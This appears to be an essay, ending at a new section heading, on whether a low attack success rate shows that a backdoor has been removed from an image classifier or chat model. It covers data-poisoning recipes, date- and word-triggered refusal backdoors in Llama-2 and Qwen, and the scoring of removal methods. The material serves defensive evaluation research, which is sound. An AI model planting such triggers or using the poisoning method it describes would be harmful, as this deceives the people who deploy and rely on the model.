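# Whether a low attack success rate shows that a backdoor has been removed from a model

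## How backdoors are planted, removed and scored

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then produces the output the attacker chose. On other inputs, it performs about as well as a model without a backdoor. Because training is expensive, many users pay an outside firm to do it or download a finished model from a public repository, and either supplier may have tampered with the model. In *BadNets*, the paper that opened the field, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out that the buyer's usual check, testing the model on held-out examples, misses the backdoor because none of those examples contains the trigger.

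Researchers have developed many methods for removing backdoors from finished models. They mostly judge these methods by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the attack still works. Researchers disagree about how much a low ASR establishes.

### Two examples

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. The supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a public test suite for image backdoors, describes the standard patch attack. A white square, three pixels by three, is placed in the bottom right corner of a picture to make the model assign it to class 0, whatever the picture shows. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, class 0 is the aeroplane. The model therefore classifies a frog as an aeroplane when the square is present, but still recognises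 the frog without it. Other attacks use less conspicuous triggers, such as a cartoon image laid over the whole picture at 20% opacity, or a slight warping.

Gu and colleagues also tried a physical trigger. They trained a traffic-sign detector on images in which stop signs with a yellow square were labelled as speed-limit signs, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. In test images, the yellow square made the detector mistake 90.3% of stop signs for speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, so a buyer would have had little reason for suspicion.

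In a language model, the trigger is text and the attacker's output can be a whole sentence. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, describes a chat model that answers normally until the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024". It then replies to all requests, even harmless ones, with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language-model backdoors, calls this kind of attack targeted refusal. Its tests show that backdoors differ considerably in strength before anyone tries to remove them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open chat model, the invented word "BadMagic" produced the refusal on 94.5% of prompts, against 2.5% of prompts without it. The date phrase produced it on only 54.9% of prompts on that model, but on 93.3% on the 13-billion-parameter version.

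### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The usual way in is through the training data. Gu and colleagues picked a random share of the training images, copied them, pasted the trigger on each copy, replaced the true label with the one the attacker wanted, and added the copies to the training set. They then trained the network on the mixture. Nothing in the network's architecture has to change. Li and colleagues write the quantity that such training minimises as a sum:

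total loss = loss on clean examples + λ × loss on poisoned examples

The clean term rewards ordinary performance, the poisoned term rewards the attacker's output whenever the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between them. The poisoned pictures may show frogs, trucks or ships, but they all have the white square and the label "aeroplane". Because the square perfectly predicts that label, the network learns to rely on it.

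The poisoned share of the training data can be small. Gu and colleagues found 10% enough for handwritten digits, and the BackdoorBench experiments use shares from 10% down to 0.1%. A larger share makes the trigger more reliable but ordinary answers slightly worse. With a single bright pixel as the trigger, the digit classifier's error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

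Attackers plant backdoors in language models in much the same way. The LessWrong author fine-tuned a chat model (trained a finished model a little further) on ordinary pairs of instruction and answer, mixed with poisoned pairs in which the instruction contains the trigger phrase and the answer is the fixed refusal. The ordinary pairs teach the model to refuse only when the trigger is present. Without them, it would learn to refuse every request, and its user would notice at once. Attackers with access to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also edit them directly, but most of the evidence on removal concerns backdoors planted by poisoning.

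Gu and colleagues also examined the neurons, or small computing units, inside their networks. In the traffic-sign detector, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The other neurons in the same layer responded to signs with or without the trigger. When neurons are separated in this way, a defender can target the ones that respond only to the trigger.

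### Three families of removal

A defender typically has the suspect model and a small set of clean examples, but does not know the trigger or the attacker's target. A defended model is the result of applying a removal method to a backdoored model.

The simplest method is fine-tuning on clean data, which is meant to overwrite the link between trigger and target. BackdoorBench gives the defender 5% of the training set for this. A variant, neural attention distillation, uses the fine-tuned model as a teacher and trains the backdoored model to match the teacher's internal attention patterns. Results depend heavily on the set-up. In *TARE*, an audit of how researchers score backdoor defences, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured an ASR of 1.5% after fine-tuning in BackdoorBench's own pipeline and 37% in a pipeline they built themselves. Both tests used a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. Results vary widely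 for language models too. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their refusal models on 100 clean examples, the success rate of the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 99.0% to 11.2%, but that of "BadMagic" fell only from 94.5% to 70.1%.

Pruning instead disables the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that triggered inputs activate different neurons, and then fine-tunes the remaining network to repair the damage. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that react more strongly than others to small adversarial changes in their weights, as neurons tied to the backdoor do. For language models, *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) reports that disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, cut the ASR by about 90%. Li and colleagues tested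 a cruder method, removing half of all weights. The average ASR for refusal fell from 84.1% to 27.2%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.66 to 11.93.

The remaining family of defences tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known example, searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign pictures from the other classes to a given class. If the pattern for one class is unusually small, the method treats the model as backdoored and the pattern as an estimate of the trigger. The defender can then prune the neurons that respond to the pattern, or use unlearning, which means pasting it on clean pictures, keeping their correct labels, and training until it no longer changes the answer. Removal therefore depends on the search, which Wu and colleagues found very unstable when they repeated it with five random seeds. The ASR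 dropped sharply when the search flagged the model and stayed high when it did not. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) applies the approach to text by having a language model generate the triggers. The ASR left after this defence ranged from 7.8% for a trigger sentence to 29.1% for a grammatical construction used as the trigger.

### Scoring the result

The person who scores a defence, unlike the defender, knows the trigger, usually because the same researchers planted it. They put the original trigger (the trigger exactly as it was at planting) on fresh test inputs and count how often the attacker's output appears. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, give the standard definition for an attack with a single target class. Let t be the target class, D the set of test inputs whose true class is not t, T(x) the input x with the trigger added, and f the model. Then

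ASR = (number of inputs x in D for which f(T(x)) = t) ÷ (number of inputs in D)

Attack success rate is measured only on inputs outside the target class, because a correct label on a target-class input is no evidence of an attack. If the target class is "aeroplane" and the tester includes aeroplanes in a test set with ten equally large classes, a perfect model without a backdoor would score 10%.

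Suppose a tester adds the white square to 1,000 pictures, none of them of aeroplanes. The backdoored model classifies 980 of them as aeroplanes, so its ASR is 98%. After the defence, the model classifies 20 of them as aeroplanes, so its ASR for the original trigger is 2%.

Evaluations also report clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly, to detect defences that stop the attack by ruining the model. A network that answers "frog" to everything has an ASR of zero but a low clean accuracy. Neither score measures how often the model classifies triggered inputs correctly. Clean accuracy leaves those inputs out, and ASR counts every answer other than "aeroplane" as a failed attack, so the 980 failed attacks in the earlier example include both right and wrong answers. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a later paper on the same test suite, therefore also lists robust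 accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class. If the defended model names 900 of the 1,000 marked pictures correctly, its robust accuracy is 90%, and the other 80 failed attacks are pictures it assigned to some other wrong class.

A classifier outputs one label from a list, so it is clear whether an attack succeeded, but a language model writes free text, and someone has to decide what counts as success. One way is string matching, in which a program checks whether the answer contains a fixed phrase. This is quick, but it misses refusals worded differently, and it can't be used when the attack has no fixed phrase, as when a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests of any kind. The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads and classifies each answer. The LessWrong author had a judge sort answers into good, strange,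 wrong and refused, then labelled 280 of them by hand and agreed with the judge on 256.

### Three models and one question

An ASR means little without a baseline. Li and colleagues also ran their triggers on the original models, before poisoning them. For targeted refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.2% with the trigger before poisoning and 94.5% after, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the later figure. In a sentiment task, where the attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong classification, the unpoisoned model already scored 53.7%, and a tester who saw only that figure might suspect a backdoor where there is none.

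Most of the arguments about removal therefore involve three models. The backdoored model comes from training on poisoned data, and the defended model is what a removal method makes of it. The never-poisoned reference comes from the same training without the poisoned examples. Xu and colleagues build theirs as a twin, with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, and with each poisoned example replaced by its unmodified original. (BackdoorBench refuses to run with no poison at all, so there the twin contains up to ten poisoned images, and they accept it only if its ASR stays below 5%.) Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, set the three side by side according to what each should do:

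| Model | Ordinary input | Input with the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned reference | Correct answer | Not the attacker's output |
| Backdoored model | Correct answer | The attacker's output |
| Defended model | Correct answer | Not the attacker's output |

The defended model matches the reference on these two tests. But it was made from the backdoored model, and after fine-tuning or pruning it still has many of that model's weights, perhaps slightly altered. If the original trigger now fails 98% of the time, can we conclude that the backdoor is gone?

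Whether a backdoor counts as removed depends on which of five criteria is used. The success-rate threshold requires the attack success rate on the original trigger to fall below a set value, often 5%. Restored normal behaviour, a stricter criterion, requires the defended model to answer triggered inputs as it would if the trigger were absent. A third criterion requires stronger triggers to fail too. These may be amplified by a fixed rule, such as a larger patch or a higher opacity, or optimised by searching for whatever change revives the attack on that particular model. The absence of internal traces requires that the network's activations (the values its neurons take) on triggered inputs no longer resemble the backdoored model's. Resistance to relearning requires that brief retraining on a few poisoned examples brings the backdoor back no faster than it would plant one in the never-poisoned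 reference model.

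## The case for a success-rate threshold

The main argument for a success-rate threshold is that people who deploy a model care about its outputs. If a detector reads a stop sign correctly despite the yellow trigger square on it, the attacker has gained nothing, even if part of the backdoor remains in the network's weights. The attack success rate measures how often the attacker's method produces the harmful output, and the threshold sets how low that rate must be for the backdoor to count as removed.

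The attack success rate (ASR) also requires no theory of how backdoors work inside a network. Another measure, trigger-activated change, is the difference in a neuron's activation between an input with the trigger and the same input without it. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) treats this difference as the ideal guide to the neurons that carry a backdoor, but points out that defenders can't compute it because they don't have the trigger. They can't compute the ASR without the trigger either, so both measures are limited to laboratory tests. But a tester who has the trigger can work out the ASR from the model's answers alone. To use trigger-activated change, the tester must also look inside the network, choose a layer and decide how large a difference is too large.

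Even researchers who look inside models tend to rely on the ASR to show that a repair worked. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) train a small set of extra weights on top of a suspect model and infer from the size and direction of the change whether the model has already learned a shortcut to some class. The method assumes that a model's behaviour may not reflect what it has learned. Yet they define a successful repair by behaviour, requiring the ASR to collapse while clean accuracy holds.

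Attack success rate is also practical to measure. A tester can show the same marked pictures to a pruned network, a fine-tuned one and one retrained from scratch on filtered data, even though the three have little in common internally. For CIFAR-10, this takes one pass for each of 9,000 pictures (the test set of 10,000 without the 1,000 aeroplanes) and no training. If the trigger still works on 60% of inputs, that is enough to show that the backdoor is still there, so the disagreement is only about low scores.

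Most of the field has accepted these arguments, at least in practice. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Researchers reported an ASR for about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences, but a clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%. Some of those defences only detect backdoors without changing the model, so their designers had less reason to measure clean accuracy. But an ASR for a removal method is almost impossible to interpret without a clean accuracy.

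### BackdoorBench and the effectiveness rating

*BackdoorBench* is the largest use of the common scale. It tests 16 defences against 12 attacks, with five proportions of poisoned data, four datasets and four network architectures, for a total of 11,492 attack-defence pairings. A public leaderboard lists the attack success rate and the model's accuracy after each defence.

A reader of such a list has to weigh two numbers against each other. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, combined them into one, the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which BackdoorBench later adopted with the same formula. Let ΔASR be the fall in attack success rate after the defence and ΔACC the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions of 1. Then

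DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] ÷ 2

The rating is 1 if the defence lowers the ASR from 100% to zero without reducing accuracy. It is 0 if accuracy falls from 100% to zero and the attack works as well as before. The "max" terms replace negative values with zero, so raising accuracy doesn't improve the rating and raising the ASR doesn't lower it.

Zhu and colleagues proposed the rating together with a defence of their own, FT-SAM. It is a form of fine-tuning that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even when the weights shift a little, and it changes neurons with large weights most, since these tend to carry the backdoor. They tested it on the cartoon-overlay attack, among others. Clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.44% and the ASR from 97.71% to 4.91%. The falls are 0.0100 and 0.9280, so the rating is (0.9280 − 0.0100 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.959, or 95.90 on the percentage scale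 that they print. Their results for other defences on CIFAR-10 show how the rating behaves:

| Attack | Defence | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | FT-SAM | 93.44%, 92.44% | 97.71%, 4.91% | 95.90 |
| Overlay | Fine-pruning | 93.44%, 92.57% | 97.71%, 8.32% | 94.26 |
| Overlay | Anti-backdoor learning | 93.44%, 74.31% | 97.71%, 0.10% | 89.24 |
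| Patch | Neural Cleanse | 91.82%, 57.22% | 93.79%, 0.90% | 79.14 |
| Smooth low-frequency pattern | Neural Cleanse | 93.01%, 93.01% | 99.06%, 99.06% | 50.00 |

(Anti-backdoor learning trains a new model on the poisoned data, picks out the examples that the network learns suspiciously fast, and trains it to unlearn them.)

In the last row, Neural Cleanse changed nothing and still got 50, so a rating in the fifties is a bad result. A defence against the patch attack that ruined the network, so that it answered "frog" to everything, would get about 56.

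The rating also can't replace a threshold. Against the overlay attack, fine-pruning fails a 5% rule but gets a higher rating than anti-backdoor learning, which passes easily but loses 19 points of accuracy. The rating depends on the initial ASR too. In a variant of the patch attack that shifts every class to the next one, the ASR started at only 74.42%. FT-SAM cut it to 1.03% with almost no loss of accuracy, but its rating was only 86.69 because there was less to remove. The rating is for ranking defences against the same attack, and whether a backdoor is gone has to be judged from the ASR itself.

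### What a pass takes for granted

Xu and colleagues had to decide when a backdoor counts as removed before they could start their audit. They wanted to measure how much accuracy a model loses when a backdoor is removed, which makes sense only for runs in which the removal worked. They counted a removal as successful if the attack success rate on the original trigger was at most 5%. This threshold is their own choice, as they acknowledge, and does not come from a benchmark. They set it before they ranked any defences, and it is far below the rate of 96 to 97% on their undefended models.

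The exact cut-off has a limited effect on the verdict. Researchers applied nine defence settings to 14 models, each of which they had poisoned and trained separately. Four settings left an average attack success rate below 2%, and three left more than 50%, so any cut-off between 2% and 25% gives the same verdict on those seven. Within that range, the choice of cut-off changes the verdict only for neural attention distillation (2.2% on average) and the lightest form of fine-pruning (6.2%).

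However, an average can hide failures on individual models. Neural attention distillation passes a 5% rule on average, but it left an ASR of 13.8% on one of the 14 models. The light fine-pruning passed on ten models but fails on average, and on its worst model the trigger still worked on 31.8% of inputs. A company repairing one suspect model needs to know how often a method fails and how badly.

A network that has stopped working passes any success-rate threshold. An early version of Xu and colleagues' code for adversarial neuron pruning produced models with 10% clean accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes, and their rule counted those models as successful removals. They therefore added an accuracy floor, which requires clean accuracy after the defence to be within 20 points of its value before. In their runs on BackdoorBench's attacks, the floor excluded 48 apparent successes of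 a single pruning method. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Abad and colleagues found that all but one of the defences they tried either left the attack working or brought clean accuracy close to zero.

Twenty points is a generous allowance. The result for anti-backdoor learning in the table above would pass, even though the model went from about one error in 15 pictures to one in four. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues set a stricter limit for pruning methods and stop pruning once accuracy has fallen by 10% of its original value. Either kind of floor only guards against counting a backdoor as removed when the model itself has been ruined. The user has to decide whether the remaining loss is acceptable.

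It is also hard to know what causes the accuracy loss. In an audit called TARE, Xu and colleagues ran each defence on a backdoored model and on its never-poisoned twin. The twin has no backdoor, so removing one can't explain any accuracy it loses. On the patch attack, fine-tuning lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 points, and I-BAU, a method that unlearns adversarial examples, lowered it by 5.70. One defence lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70.

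With some attacks, the defences even appeared to improve a model that had never been poisoned. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. For three of its sixteen attacks, BackdoorBench ships a schedule that would first reduce the adjustments only after training ends, so the models stay undertrained. For one of these, the warping attack, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation appeared to improve the never-poisoned twin by 1.84 points on average. When Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule, the same three defences worsened the twin by 0.78 points. The effectiveness rating hides such gains because its formula counts them as zero. None of this affects the ASR column, but it means a report on removal should include the defence's effect on a clean model, as Abad and colleagues also recommend. Most of the papers they reviewed omit it.

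Even a classifier that was never poisoned can have an ASR above zero, because it may mistake some pictures for the attacker's target class. The never-poisoned twin for the patch attack misclassified 6.3% of ordinary pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.7% of pictures from other classes would be classified as aeroplanes, the target, without any backdoor. A trigger that covers the whole picture makes mistakes more likely and raises this figure.

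Xu and colleagues measured attack success rates (ASR) between 0.6% and 4.5% on the twins they accepted as controls. The upper end needs some caution, because they excluded twins above 5% and some twins were not entirely free of poison. With the overlay trigger, ten poisoned images were enough to raise the twin's ASR to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a model trained without that trigger.

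The same residual ASR can therefore mean different things. If a defended model and a never-poisoned reference model both score 4%, the test shows no trace of the backdoor. If the defended model scores 4% but the reference scores 0.6%, the trigger is still moving images into the target class at nearly seven times the normal rate. The defended model passes a 5% threshold in both cases, so the threshold can't distinguish them without a baseline.

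A low attack success rate (ASR) after a defence is evidence that the backdoor was removed only if the ASR was high before. Xu and colleagues trained eleven models with the warping attack, changing only the random seed. In eight of them, the trigger worked on 94 to 99% of inputs. In the other three, it worked on 75%, 64% and 37%. Clean accuracy was normal in all eleven, so only a test with the trigger could have revealed the difference. Anyone who had trained just one model would have had a better than one in four chance of testing a defence against a weak backdoor. Xu and colleagues required an ASR of at least 90% before the defence. That rule suits a comparison of defences, but it excludes attacks designed to have a low ASR.

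The gap between fine-tuning's results in BackdoorBench's pipeline and in the one Xu and colleagues built looks even wider when counted in passes. At a 5% threshold, fine-tuning cleared the backdoor from all 11 models in the first pipeline and one of eight in the second. The pipelines differ in several ways, including the network and the share of poisoned data, so this comparison can't show which difference matters. Other runs narrow it down a little. Xu and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the size of the steps in which fine-tuning adjusts the weights, in their own pipeline. Fine-tuning cleared none of 14 models at a rate of 0.01, one at 0.02 and all 14 at 0.05. The attack matters at least as much. The three defences that had cleared the patch attack every time in BackdoorBench's pipeline succeeded in one of 69 runs against four other attacks, including the overlay.

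A threshold can support the claim that "fine-tuning with these settings brought this attack below 5% in eleven models out of eleven", but not the general claim that "fine-tuning removes backdoors". Most published figures rest on less evidence than that. In the first version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues fixed the random seed at 0 for all 8,000 evaluations, so each result is reproducible but comes from a single run.

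Tuning a defence on triggered inputs can also inflate its score, though less obviously. Adversarial neuron pruning needs a cut-off that determines how many neurons to remove, and BackdoorBench picks the one that gives the best result on the triggered test set, which a real defender would not have. When Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off without using the ASR, pruning lowered the accuracy of the never-poisoned twin by 6.44 points instead of 2.49. Researchers should test with the trigger only after they have fixed every setting of the defence.

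### How many trials

An ASR is an estimate from a sample of inputs. With 9,000 pictures, a measured 5% has a margin of error of only about half a percentage point either way. Tests of language models often use far fewer inputs, because each answer takes time to generate and a person or another model has to read it.

Take a test with 256 prompts in which the attack never succeeds. The true rate may still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no success in 256 independent trials would be (1 − p)^256. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.2%, but can't say that it is zero. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

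If the attack succeeds on ten of 256 prompts, the measured attack success rate is 3.9%, which passes a 5% rule. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%, so the true rate could well be above the threshold. A stricter rule would compare the threshold with the upper end of that interval instead of the measured value. The tester could then allow at most six successes in 256 prompts, or 2.3%, and still have 95% confidence that the true rate is under 5%.

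These calculations cover only the choice of inputs for a given defended model. They don't estimate what would happen if someone trained and defended another one. For that question, each model counts as one observation, and the samples are much smaller. By the same reasoning as above, clearing eleven models out of eleven is compatible with a failure rate of up to 24% among future models. Ten more training runs would therefore strengthen the evidence on fine-tuning much more than ten thousand more test pictures would.

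### How low is low enough

Suppose the true ASR is 5%. A single attempt will probably fail, but attackers can try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 5% and 32 attempts, a number some evaluators of AI agents use, that chance is 81%. The table gives the same chance for lower rates. It also gives the number of trials, all without a success, that a tester would need to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the one in the first column.

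| True ASR | Chance of at least one success in 32 attempts | Trials without a success needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 59 |
| 1% | 28% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The formula makes a 5% threshold look weak, but it assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. An image classifier gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so if a marked picture fails once, 31 repeats will fail too, and the attacker has to find a different picture. Similar pictures are also likely to fail together, so 32 photographs of one stop sign may give the attacker little more chance of success than one photograph.

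Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An ASR of 5% on a classifier means that one picture in twenty works, and that picture works every time. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for such pictures in private and then needs only one attempt.

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so repeating a prompt can give a different result, but some prompts may be more susceptible than others. If a model's trigger always works on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, someone who repeats one randomly chosen prompt 32 times has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who tries 32 different prompts has an 81% chance. If the trigger instead works 5% of the time on every prompt, both have an 81% chance. The two models have the same attack success rate, but testers can tell them apart by running each prompt several times.

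The average can hide differences between classes in the same way. An ASR of 5% over nine equally large classes might come from 5% in each, or from 45% in one and none in the other eight. If that one class is stop signs, its 45% rate matters more than the average.

Defenders of the threshold have a good answer to most of these objections, which is that the limit can be set according to the stakes and need not be 5%. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, a trigger that works one time in twenty is a nuisance. If 2,000 cars a day with the same detector pass a stop sign with a trigger sticker on it, a 5% success rate could mean 100 misread signs a day. A developer who wants less than a 5% chance of any success in 32 independent attempts needs a true rate below 0.16%. Showing that takes about 1,870 trials without a success. A higher rate may be tolerable where failed attempts are likely to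 expose the attacker.

The baseline limits how strict the threshold can be. If a model that has never seen the overlay trigger already has an attack success rate of 2 to 3%, a threshold of 0.1% would fail clean models along with backdoored ones. A carmaker might still insist on it, because a misread sign is just as dangerous when no attacker planted the error. But the test would then measure the model's general robustness, and failing it would no longer be evidence of a backdoor. This problem can disappear with text triggers. Xu and colleagues also backdoored a language model to produce a fixed piece of text after a rare word, and the attack success rate was zero in all eight counterparts that had never been poisoned.

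It seems best, then, to separate whether the remaining success rate is low enough for a given use from whether any of the original trigger's effect is left. The first question requires an absolute limit, which depends on the stakes and the likely number of attempts. Answering the second requires a comparison with the never-poisoned reference, which no fixed percentage can replace.

### What to run and report

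An evaluator using the threshold should choose it and the accuracy floor before seeing any results, and give reasons for both. The evaluator then trains several backdoored models with different random seeds and, for each, a reference model with the same recipe but no poisoned data. Before applying the defence, the evaluator must confirm that the original trigger works on every backdoored model. The defence is then applied to both the backdoored and reference models, with settings that do not depend on the triggered test inputs. Finally, the evaluator tests all the models on the same fresh inputs, with and without the trigger, using no triggered inputs from the target class.

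The report should give, for each model:

- the ASR before and after the defence, as a count of successes and trials, with a confidence interval
- the ASR of the never-poisoned reference on the same inputs
- the clean accuracy of both models before and after the defence
- the ASR for each original class or type of prompt and, if answers vary at random, for repeated attempts on the same prompt

A paper that uses a success-rate threshold should also report how many models passed, the worst model's score, the attack, the share of poisoned data, the network, the amount of clean data the defender had and the defence's settings. For a language model, it should include the rule or judge that decides what counts as a success.

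A result in this form might read, with invented numbers: "Before fine-tuning, the original trigger worked on at least 94% of inputs in all ten models. Afterward, it worked on between 0.5% and 1.1% of 9,000 inputs, compared with 0.6% to 0.9% for reference models that were never poisoned. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. All ten models pass at 5%, a limit we chose because failed attempts would be visible to the operator."

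## The view that normal behaviour must return

On a stricter view, a backdoor is gone only when the trigger no longer changes how the model handles an input. A low attack success rate (ASR) can't show this, because ASR counts every answer other than the attacker's as a failed attack. Suppose an attacker has trained a chat model to refuse any prompt that contains a certain phrase, and after a repair it refuses in different words. Its ASR may be close to zero, but the model still refuses a request for a recipe if the request contains the phrase.

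### A refusal in different words

The LessWrong author mentioned earlier found this problem in two chat models with about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The author gave both models the date backdoor described earlier, with its fixed answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that". The author then tried to remove it with two methods from *Backdoor Attribution*.

Both methods begin by ranking the model's attention heads by their effect on the backdoor. The tester records a head's average output on prompts with the trigger, substitutes it for the head's output on a prompt without the trigger, and measures how much more probable the refusal becomes. Let y be the attacker's sentence, n its length in tokens (words or parts of words), x an ordinary prompt and ā the head's average output on triggered prompts. Then

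effect of the head = P(y | x, head output set to ā)^(1/n) − P(y | x)^(1/n)

The exponent 1/n converts the probability of the whole sentence into an average per token, so long sentences don't automatically score lower than short ones. The tester averages the effect over many prompts.

The simpler method, ablation, sets the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The other method adds up the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the model's internal state at one layer. The vector seems to carry the backdoor. When *Backdoor Attribution* added it to Llama-2's internal state on prompts without the trigger, the model gave the fixed refusal up to 66% of the time.

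The paper's headline result, that disabling 3% of the attention heads cuts the ASR by about 90%, comes from other backdoors in Llama-2. For the fixed-refusal backdoor, disabling 32 heads lowered the ASR from 100% to only 69.5% in Llama-2 and 90.6% in Qwen. Subtracting the vector worked better, lowering the ASR to 4.7% in Llama-2 and 25.0% in Qwen.

The LessWrong author repeated these tests on 256 triggered prompts that the models had not seen in training. The success rates were broadly similar: with 32 heads disabled, 65% for Llama-2 and 74% for Qwen. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted the answers into four groups:

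- good, if the answer was appropriate and accurate
- strange, if it was appropriate but contained irrelevant material or small typing errors
- wrong, if it contained something false, missed the question or ignored part of the instruction
- refused, if the model declined or made up an excuse

By this count, Llama-2 with 32 heads disabled still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts. It had switched to some version of "We are sorry" in 58 of the 256 answers, all of which counted as failed attacks in the attack success rate.

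As the author disabled more heads, Qwen gave more good answers but also more wrong ones. On prompts without the trigger, its answers began to get worse with two heads disabled, while the attack success rate on triggered prompts did not fall noticeably until four were disabled. No setting weakened the backdoor while leaving ordinary answers intact. Qwen also started to refuse harmless requests.

### The behavioural attack success rate

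To put the vector's results on the same scale as the ASR, the author defined a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal ÷ expected share of good answers)

The expected share is the percentage of good answers the model gives without the trigger. It is well below 100% because small models often answer badly anyway. For Llama-2 it was 65.63%. Before the repair, none of its answers to triggered prompts were good, so the behavioural ASR was 100%. Subtracting the vector at the most favourable layer raised the share of good answers to 30.47%. This is 46.4% of the expected share (30.47 ÷ 65.63), so the behavioural ASR fell to 53.6%. The repair therefore reduced the behavioural ASR by 46%, compared with 95% for the ordinary ASR.

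| Model and method | Reduction in ASR | Reduction judged by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, backdoor vector | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen, backdoor vector | 75% | 28% |
| Llama-2, 32 heads disabled | 30% | 1% |

The 1% corresponds to the 99% of prompts that Llama-2 still refused. The ASR column comes from *Backdoor Attribution*, which tested on prompts from the training data, while the behavioural column comes from new prompts. In the author's own test, disabling 32 heads lowered Llama-2's ASR by 34 points, so the mismatch makes little difference in that row.

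Choosing the layer with the lowest ASR would also have been a mistake, because the ASR fell even when only the wording of the refusal changed. In Llama-2, it was lowest when the author subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." They no longer matched the target string because the model had dropped "I am". Good answers were most common at layer 11, which had ten times as many as layer 20 and less than half as many refusals. The 46% reduction in the table is for the layer with the most good answers. At layer 20, at most about 3% of answers were good, which would make the reduction about 5%.

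This may be because the refusal is already largely fixed at layer 20, so the subtraction only disturbs the phrasing, while at layer 11 enough processing remains to produce a normal answer. Nobody has tested this directly.

### How far the reproduction can be trusted

The evidence that string matching missed refusals is strong, since anyone can recognise "We are sorry" as a refusal. The author disagreed with the judge on 24 of the 280 hand-labelled answers and, after reviewing them, attributed 13 to the judge's mistakes and 11 to their own. That gives the judge an error rate of about 5%, which is too low to explain the difference between 65% and 99%. Its errors matter more for the vector, where the result depends on whether an answer is good or merely strange. The author also read the judge's reasoning before settling the disagreements, so the estimate of its accuracy isn't independent.

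More seriously, the behavioural ASR counts a wrong answer as a failure whether the backdoor is still active or the repair has damaged the model. Applying the same repair to prompts without the trigger would separate these causes, but the author reports this check only for the disabled heads, not for the vector. The figure of 53.6% is therefore not the share of prompts on which Llama-2's backdoor survived.

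The reproduction is also narrow, with one author, two small models and one kind of backdoor. The methods it reproduces were meant mainly for analysis. *Backdoor Attribution* describes itself as a causal analysis framework, and *SafeSeek* (2026), a paper on locating the parts of language models that affect safety, lists it among attribution methods. If disabling a head makes the attacker's exact sentence rarer, that is enough to show that the head contributes to the backdoor, whatever the model writes instead.

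But *Backdoor Attribution* also claims that subtracting the vector can "completely neutralize" the backdoor. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of the paper listed at ICML 2026. Supporting that claim requires measuring output quality, which *Backdoor Attribution* does not do.

Some independent evidence suggests that head ablation is a weak repair. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, reversed the changes that poisoned training had made to particular parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor still worked after they reversed all the changes to the attention modules, but it disappeared when they instead reversed the changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. The failure of head ablation is therefore poor evidence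 about fine-tuning, which can change the feed-forward layers too. The scoring error does apply to other methods, wherever a tester relies on one fixed string.

### When the trigger leads to another wrong class

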